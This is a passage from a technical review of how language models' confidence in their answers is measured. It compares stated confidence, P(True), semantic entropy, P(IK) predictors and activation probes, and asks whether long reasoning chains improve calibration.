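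Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object to calibration error for a different reason. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. Phan and colleagues treat the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning false answers given with confidence, but a low error would not show that the false answers had gone. An accurate 0% would still tell a monitor to discard the answer, but the monitor would have to discard every answer this model gave.

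### Better scores and better self-knowledge

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 appear in both of the newer tests. They got about 80% of ConfidenceBench right, with ECEs of 0.086 and 0.069. On Humanity's Last Exam, their RMS calibration errors were 0.50 and 0.46. RMS error is always at least as large as ECE on the same bins, but a difference this size comes mostly from the questions. On harder questions, these models often state high confidence in wrong answers, which a buyer could not tell from ConfidenceBench alone.

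So a falling calibration error is evidence of better self-knowledge, a model's ability to judge its own answers, only if it falls by more than accuracy accounts for. Comparing models with similar accuracy removes most of this problem. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), two models got 21.6% and 20.3% right in August 2025, but their calibration errors were 72 and 34, so the second was far less overconfident. Even this difference could arise because the second model states lower confidence in general. Scale AI's table doesn't include AUROC, which would show whether that model also tended to state lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

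Accuracy has kept rising. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 61.4%. A model with that accuracy that stated 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 39, lower than Claude Opus 4.6's 46.

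## Confidence read from repeated answers and internal states

A monitor can estimate a model's confidence without relying on the number the model writes. It can ask the model to grade its own answer in a separate step, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or use a small predictor, trained on earlier right and wrong answers, to read the model's internal activations. These methods differ in how much computation they need, what access to the model they require, and whether someone must first grade a set of answers.

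### P(True): the model marks its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues measure a model's confidence by having it mark its own answer. A new prompt shows the model the question and the answer it has already written, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence, which they call P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A). Computing it requires one short extra pass and access to token probabilities.

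A model has more trouble spotting its own wrong answers than the human-written ones in the earlier true/false test, because the answers it writes are those it gives high probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size they tested were better at judging whether smaller models' answers were right than at judging their own.

P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no labelled examples, and it typically lay close to 50%. Adding twenty correctly labelled examples made calibration reasonable but changed AUROC much less. The examples mainly teach the model what scale to use, so P(True) needs a little labelled data to be usable.

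Showing the model several of its own answers helped further. For example, the model is given the question of who was the third US president, along with five sampled answers (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington), and must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The extra samples improved the Brier score on all the short-answer tasks but helped less on school word problems and programming, where answers are long. Combining them with twenty marked examples gave the best Brier score in every case. The method requires five answers instead of one, and some of the gain may come from showing the model which answer recurs.

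Later tests on tuned models are less encouraging. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 on three models. For the Gemini model, its AUROC was 0.507, compared with 0.812 for the confidence the model stated in words. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applied self-marking to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on school science questions and found an ECE of 0.32 or 0.34, depending on the prompt. This was slightly better than the 0.38 from the token probabilities of the answer options, but still far too high for the scores to be used without correction.

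### Semantic entropy: counting meanings

The best-known method based on repeated answers appeared in *Nature*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues had introduced earlier. It needs only the question as input and has three steps:

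1. Sample ten answers from the model at temperature 1.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups.

With $P(c \mid x)$ for the total probability of the answers to question $x$ that fall in meaning group $c$, added up as in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory,

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

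A "discrete" version replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples that fall in group $c$. It needs only the text of the answers and performed about as well.

In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D. Suppose that of ten answers, six give G12C, three give G12D and one names some other protein. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten answers were worded slightly differently, an entropy computed over exact strings would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, whatever the answers meant.

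| Ten answers fall into groups of | Share of largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The three middle rows have different entropies but the same share for the largest group. But an entropy of 0.90 is not a probability, so nobody can call it calibrated until they have used marked answers to measure how often answers at that level are right. The share of the largest group is already a probability, and Nakkiran and colleagues found it well calibrated in base models.

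Farquhar and colleagues tested six tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets. The average AUROC across the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) with up to twenty marked examples in the prompt, 0.691 for entropy over wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' final internal states. Neither form of entropy needs marked answers, yet entropy over wording did about as well as the two methods that use them.

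The method also works to some extent on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers detected false claims better than a version of P(True) did, although P(True) was slightly ahead once the most doubtful fifth of the claims were excluded. The test was small, and the procedure requires many more calls to the model.

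Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. One model, asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as two different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy detects answers that change from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a mistake will repeat it every time, so its entropy is zero, the same as if it had given the correct answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover this case.

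Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They count an error as self-consistent if fifteen further samples all mean the same as the model's wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models. The study sampled at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, answers would vary more, so fewer errors would count as self-consistent.

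The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse in the top row is almost guaranteed by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their agreement across repeated answers. The other two rows are more informative. They show that a repeated error is harder to distinguish from knowledge by any method, including reading the model's internal states, though those states still hold some usable information.

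A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that reads a second model's internal states as that model processes the answer, AUROC on repeated errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

### The price of a sample from a reasoning model

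Sampling ten one-sentence answers takes little compute, but each extra sample from a reasoning model requires a whole new chain of thought. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so they examined what can be gained from only a few samples. They ran three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement between samples, and a plain average of the two.

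| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two samples separated correct from incorrect answers better than either signal alone did over eight. Agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, so it ranks answers very coarsely, and stated confidence orders the answers within each group. Del and colleagues measured only this ability to separate correct from incorrect answers, so the averaged score would still need recalibration before anyone read it as a probability.

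A much smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), used GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, those differences could easily be due to chance. All three were weak on competition mathematics.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

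Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing any answer. For each training question they sampled 30 answers and graded them, so a question with 20 right answers got a target of two thirds. They then added a small output unit to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the target. Training takes a lot of computation and requires the model's weights and an answer key, but the trained model can then estimate P(IK) for a new question in a single pass.

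They trained one version on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
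| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Distribution shift can put a learned confidence signal's probabilities at the wrong level or make its ranking of questions unreliable, and the table has an example of each. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were at the wrong level, so its Brier score was poor until arithmetic was added to the training data. Rescaling the probabilities using a few dozen marked answers would probably have fixed much of that. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to everything and its ranking was close to useless, which rescaling could not have fixed. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got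 by giving 50% to every passage. The predictor had presumably learned what makes a trivia question hard, which is little help in judging whether a model can predict the last word of a story.

It is impossible to know how such a predictor's confidence will go wrong on a new task without grading some answers from that task. Training on more varied tasks helps, since the four-task version did better on GSM8K without having been trained on it. It was still poorly calibrated there, but it was overconfident, whereas the trivia version had been mostly underconfident.

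It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models of equal size with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged 46% to 48% on the questions that only it could answer and about 41% on those that only the other could. That gap of about six points is real but small, so P(IK) probably reflects mostly the general difficulty of the question. It also depends on context. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

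### Probes under distribution shift

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged, so training one takes far less compute than training P(IK). Most probes learn from answers marked right or wrong. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes the semantic entropy probe, which learns to predict semantic entropy from a single pass and so avoids repeated sampling. Its training needs no answer key, but it must also miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because the semantic entropy values it learns from miss them.

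Probes trained on trivia generalize somewhat better than P(IK) did, but not to math problems. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a linear probe trained on TriviaQA, using only the question, transferred to other factual question sets better than the baselines did. On the math problems in GSM8K, it stayed near chance regardless of how much training data it had. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that for a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model at high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a nonlinear probe.

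Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, ran the most systematic test. They trained over 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with 1,800 examples, and made the training data less and less like the test data. Their score measures how much the remaining answers improve when the most doubtful ones are discarded, as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would give, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The baseline is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which needs no training. The rows below show results for Llama with the simplest probe, which was among the most robust.

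| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe (answer probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the trained probe beats the untrained baseline only on the kind of data it was trained on. Of the eleven probing methods tested, only one beat the baseline on other kinds of data, by 0.02 in one setting. On long answers, the baseline is useless, and the probes are hardly better on data unlike their training data. These long-answer results depend on the automatic grader. When a language model did the grading, the same probe's scores on unfamiliar data rose to between 0.08 and 0.14, which is still poor.

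Stacey and colleagues found that a linear probe still works when trained afresh on each dataset, so the activations still carry information about correctness under distribution shift. But the relationship between activations and correctness changes, so a boundary learned on one dataset is misplaced on another. Tan and colleagues' probes lost less performance when they moved between trivia and science questions, presumably because those two datasets are similar. Probes that read a middle layer and average over all the answer's tokens held up best under shift. These choices made little difference on familiar data, so testing only on such data would not reveal a fragile probe.

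### The EACL 2026 benchmark

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared more than ten estimators on the long outputs of reasoning models. Their benchmark, presented in March 2026 at EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics, contains 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and, to include distribution shift, tested them on six other datasets covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. They graded each answer by exact matching or with a small language model.

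| Estimator | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Probe on single reasoning steps | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.639 |
| Simple network over the activations of all steps | 0.165 | 0.653 |
| Graph network over the activations of all steps | 0.150 | 0.653 |
| Classifier that reads the text of the trace | 0.160 | **0.672** |
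| Same classifier, with the steps marked out | **0.148** | 0.670 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues stress a trade-off between discrimination and calibration, since the method with the best AUROC is not the one with the best ECE. The last two rows weaken that reading, because the bottom one has the best ECE and an AUROC within 0.002 of the best. It matters more that AUROC is low for every method. On MedMCQA, the medical exam set, nearly every method's reliability curve was almost flat, so high-confidence answers were hardly more likely to be right than low-confidence ones.

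Among methods that read a model's activations, elaborate graph networks did about as well as a simple network over the same data. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore suspect that the activations, which they summarised step by step, limit performance. A classifier that read only the text did slightly better.

The probe on single steps comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported high accuracy and well-calibrated scores and used the probe to stop reasoning early, saving 24% of the tokens. The probe probably did poorly in this benchmark because the datasets and the purpose were different. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out every method based on repeated answers because generating the traces would have taken too much compute, so the benchmark doesn't show whether agreement between answers would have done better.

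### Which method suits which monitor

| | P(True) | Repeated answers | Trained predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers needed | About 20, for usable calibration | None | 1,800 to 10,000 in the tests above |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Text only | Internal activations or weights |
| Cost per question | One short pass | About ten answers plus grouping; two may do if combined with stated confidence | One pass, after training |
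| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.70 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, 0.51–0.61 on tables | 0.79 in the same tests, near chance on repeated errors | 0.86 on familiar trivia, 0.61 on LAMBADA |
| Calibration | Poor without examples | Good for base models' short answers; entropy needs conversion | Good on familiar data, poor on new tasks |

Sampling is the only one of the three methods that works with a commercial model that returns only text, and it costs more as answers get longer. For a developer who has the weights and graded answers from the actual task, a probe trained on those answers is the best choice, since no other method in these tests takes as little compute to run or performs as well on data similar to those answers.

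A probe needs a fallback if the task may change after training. Stacey and colleagues built one that measures how far each question is from the training data and relies less on the probe and more on the answer's token probability as that distance grows. On short answers, this method scored between 0.57 and 0.67 in all five settings for both models. On long answers outside the training data, it did no better than chance.

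## Whether long reasoning makes confidence more accurate

A reasoning model's chain of thought makes repeated sampling compute-intensive, but it could also make the model's final stated confidence more accurate, because the model can recall more evidence, try other answers and find mistakes as it reasons. Two studies reached opposite conclusions on whether it does. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared.

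### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same four families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts. The other four contain mathematical and non-mathematical multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard exams that cover many subjects. After each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%).

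The reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 pairings. In the other three, all on multiple-choice sets, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues explain that the answer options gave an ordinary model a hint about its own errors, since it tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among them and 85% when it had to choose the closest one.

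The factual sets give the fairest comparison, because long reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. The table shows three of the pairs on NonambigQA. The fifth column gives the Brier score each model would have got if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
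| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.250 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.230 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.245 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.250 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.248 | 0.743 |

All three reasoning models were better calibrated than their counterparts despite being less accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the improvement. They stated lower confidence. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the expected calibration error, so R1-Distill-Qwen's average confidence was at most 69%. Qwen2.5-Instruct's was about 81% if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

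The reasoning models were better calibrated than the ordinary models, but still not well calibrated. Only R1-Distill-Qwen beat its constant baseline, by 0.009. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, the reasoning models had Brier scores of 0.275 to 0.385, compared with 0.416 to 0.459 for the ordinary models. All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

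The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. The ordinary models went through preference tuning, which tends to inflate confidence, while R1-Distill-Qwen learned from reasoning text on top of a base model. Part of its advantage may therefore come from skipping preference tuning. Qwen3 should allow a cleaner comparison because it is a single model that can switch its long reasoning on or off. Its ECE on NonambigQA was 0.403 with reasoning off and 0.226 with it on. However, the main tables give identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and for another model, QwQ, in all sixteen columns, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

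A second experiment by Yoon and colleagues is better controlled because it leaves the models' weights unchanged. They put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of the ordinary models. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 also improved, but their ECE fell by only 0.04 to 0.05. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from writing out this kind of reasoning.

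### Doubts in the chain and the final number

In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence changes while its answer to a history question stays "Cleisthenes" throughout. Its confidence rises when it recalls a second fact that fits him, drops when it considers Pericles, and recovers when it rejects Pericles.

To see whether such movements improve calibration, they cut each reasoning chain at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer and state its confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily towards the end of the chain. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no chain at all.

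They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and asked the model to answer again from the edited text. Another model, GPT-4.1, did most of the editing.

| Chain that the model received | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
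| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Editing the reasoning chain to keep only the passages that support the final answer left ECE about as bad as having no chain at all. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most for calibration. But the edited chain was a one-sided argument, and a person who read only one side would probably be too sure as well. The experiment therefore shows that the final confidence number depends on the doubts in the text. It is weaker evidence that the search itself gives the model a better estimate.

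Without hedges in its chain of reasoning, the model stated 95% or 65% almost every time and became more overconfident, so the hedges had been lowering its final confidence. Yet AUROC rose on both sets. Using only two confidence levels normally lowers AUROC because ties count one half, so the rise suggests that the model had hedged right answers as well as wrong ones. Counting the hedges in a chain would therefore help a reader predict the stated confidence, but would help less in judging whether the answer is right.

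### Distillation, reinforcement learning and "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to produce long chains of reasoning by fine-tuning it on chains written by a stronger model, which is called distillation, or by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. To separate the effects of these methods, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested an ordinary model, a distilled model and a model trained by reinforcement learning after distillation, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also compared DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

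The table shows two of their six test sets. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and SimpleQA is a set of questions about obscure facts. The Skywork model was made by training the distilled model further.

| Model | AIME: accuracy | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
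| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

On mathematics, ECE fell by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale after distillation, but this alone is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the distilled one, so ECE fell because the distilled model was right far more often. The Skywork result is better evidence. That model solved fewer problems than the distilled model but had a lower ECE, because its average confidence was at most 70%. AUROC also rose at each stage, meaning that confidence became better at separating solved problems from failed ones. AIME has only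 60 questions, which the models answered five times each, but ECE followed a similar pattern on graduate-level science questions.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code improved confidence on other subjects that need reasoning. On obscure facts, it barely helped the smaller models. The distilled model's ECE was worse than the ordinary model's, the Skywork model's ECE returned to the ordinary model's level, and AUROC did not change. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with model size.

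Zeng and colleagues computed the ECE figures for facts only over questions that the model tried to answer, so the figures don't reflect how much less often the reasoning models declined. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second factual set, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, the distilled model 76 and the Skywork model 63. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time, so declining them was sensible.

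Losing this caution explains only part of the higher ECE. On the questions that all three same-size models answered, ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, 0.640 for the distilled reasoning model and 0.600 for the Skywork reasoning model. The distilled models start from a base model, as Yoon's R1-Distill-Qwen does, so they may never have learned to decline questions. In that case, the cause would be missing tuning rather than long reasoning.

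### More effort on the same questions

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA. They did not test models without reasoning for comparison, so their results show how well calibrated these four models are but not whether reasoning improved their calibration.

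Most of the stated confidences were above 85%. Calibration was good on the two benchmarks where every model got over 90% right and poor on SimpleQA, where none reached 40%. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its ECE was −0.69 for Claude and almost exactly −1 for Gemini. This is a nearly pure case of the hard-easy effect, since confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions. SimpleQA also makes overconfidence look worse because its questions were chosen from those that earlier OpenAI models missed.

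The researchers could set how long the model reasons only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which they tested at low, medium and high effort. The abstract reports that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average in the paper, more effort gave higher accuracy and better calibration. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning helped with the questions.

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%.
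- On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps but which the models mostly got right, little changed.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

The evidence for growing overconfidence comes from SimpleQA and from another test limited to questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy there is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Selecting only failures guarantees that any model looks overconfident, as the filter did for Humanity's Last Exam, but it does not explain why confidence rose with effort. Mei and colleagues suggest that the model reinforces its own mistaken reasoning.

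*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) turns that suggestion into a formal model, in which a language model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens and every later token tends to support it. Confidence therefore grows with length while the chance of being right stays the same. The proof assumes that the language model never revises the hypothesis, which is the point in dispute. The experiment uses 47 trick questions and 1,368 responses, of which only 574 were usable. It varied the amount of reasoning only for Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, and did so by changing the wording of the prompt.

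| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Printed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns cannot both be right. With the definition of ECE that Hiremath and Hiremath give,

$$\bigl|\overline{\text{conf}}-\overline{\text{acc}}\bigr|=\Bigl|\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|\le\text{ECE}$$

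so ECE must be at least 0.493 in the first row. If the gap column is the correct one, overconfidence was largest with no reasoning and halved after two or three sentences, which counts against the preprint's title. The study should carry almost no weight either way.

Zeng and colleagues compared long and short reasoning chains on science questions. Longer chains had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens. This comparison does not measure the effect of extra reasoning, because hard questions produce long chains. But a long chain is a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the models' stated confidence partly reflects this.

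### Asking for a second look

When a model's reasoning leads it to a wrong answer, reviewing that reasoning afresh might catch the error. Mei and colleagues gave the same model the question, its reasoning chain and its answer in a new session and asked only for a confidence. A neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse on average. Prompts that told the model to find flaws lowered ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most of all on SimpleQA. In one case, o3-mini gave a wrong date for an art commission with 75% confidence, then lowered its confidence to 20% after listing the weak points in its reasoning.

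With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the review backfired. The share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Even where the review worked, it may only have lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike. That reduces ECE on hard questions, where models are overconfident, whether or not the model found the real flaws. On the easier StrategyQA, the harshest prompt made ECE slightly worse, as we would expect from a general drop in confidence. AUROC would show whether confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. Zeng and colleagues also tried a second round of self-assessment, with mixed results. DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while Qwen2.5-14B's on FreshQA fell from 0.436 to 0.287.

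### Why a chain of thought breaks sampled confidence

The studies discussed so far all measure a model's stated confidence. Sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree, can be too low instead. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident on the same kinds of problem when they first reasoned step by step.

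Their theory of pretraining predicts calibration only if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. A chain of thought is useful because the model does not know its answer in advance, so this condition fails where reasoning helps. In those cases the theory does not guarantee calibration, and it does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

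Confidence comes out too low because wrong chains end in many different answers. Suppose a model gets each of six steps right 92% of the time, independently. About 61% of its chains reach the right answer (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61), and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The majority answer is then right almost 100% of the time, but its share of the chains, which serves as the confidence, is only about 61%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but its lead was weak.

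This underconfidence applies only to the majority answer. A single chain sampled from the model in the example is right 61% of the time, so a 61% share is accurate for it. A monitor should therefore adjust the share upwards only if it uses the majority answer. The adjustment also needs labelled examples from the task, because the share is not underconfident on every task. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, where wrong answers can win the vote.

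### Questions with several valid answers

When a task requires finding every solution, a model can be overconfident that its list is complete. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, built 1,700 such problems. Some require finding all the course timetables that avoid clashes, and others all subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. The researchers compared stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found.

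On the timetables, ECE was above 0.78 for all three ordinary models. Long reasoning reduced it to below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but ECE stayed above 0.56 for the open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. As the number of solutions grew, the reasoning models stated lower confidence, while the ordinary models' confidence did not change even though they found a smaller share of the solutions.

The size of these errors depends on what the confidence refers to. On the subset problems, 86% of the solutions that Qwen3-8B listed with long reasoning were valid, but it found only 21% of all solutions. Its ECE against recall was 0.683, so its average confidence was at most about 90%. That figure is nearly right if the model was rating the solutions it listed, but far too high if it was rating the completeness of the list. On the timetables, only 55% of its listed solutions were valid and its confidence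 was up to 87%, so it may well have been overconfident in both senses.

More searching improved the lists of solutions more than the calibration of the model's confidence. When Guan and colleagues pooled the solutions from 32 separate chains, Qwen3-8B's recall on the timetables rose from 10% to 50%, but ECE fell only from 0.772 to 0.643.

### What remains of the disagreement

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones. Their figures also support Mei's finding of overconfidence, since every reasoning model they tested had an ECE of at least 0.195 on NonambigQA. In the later benchmark of estimators for reasoning models, stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.603.

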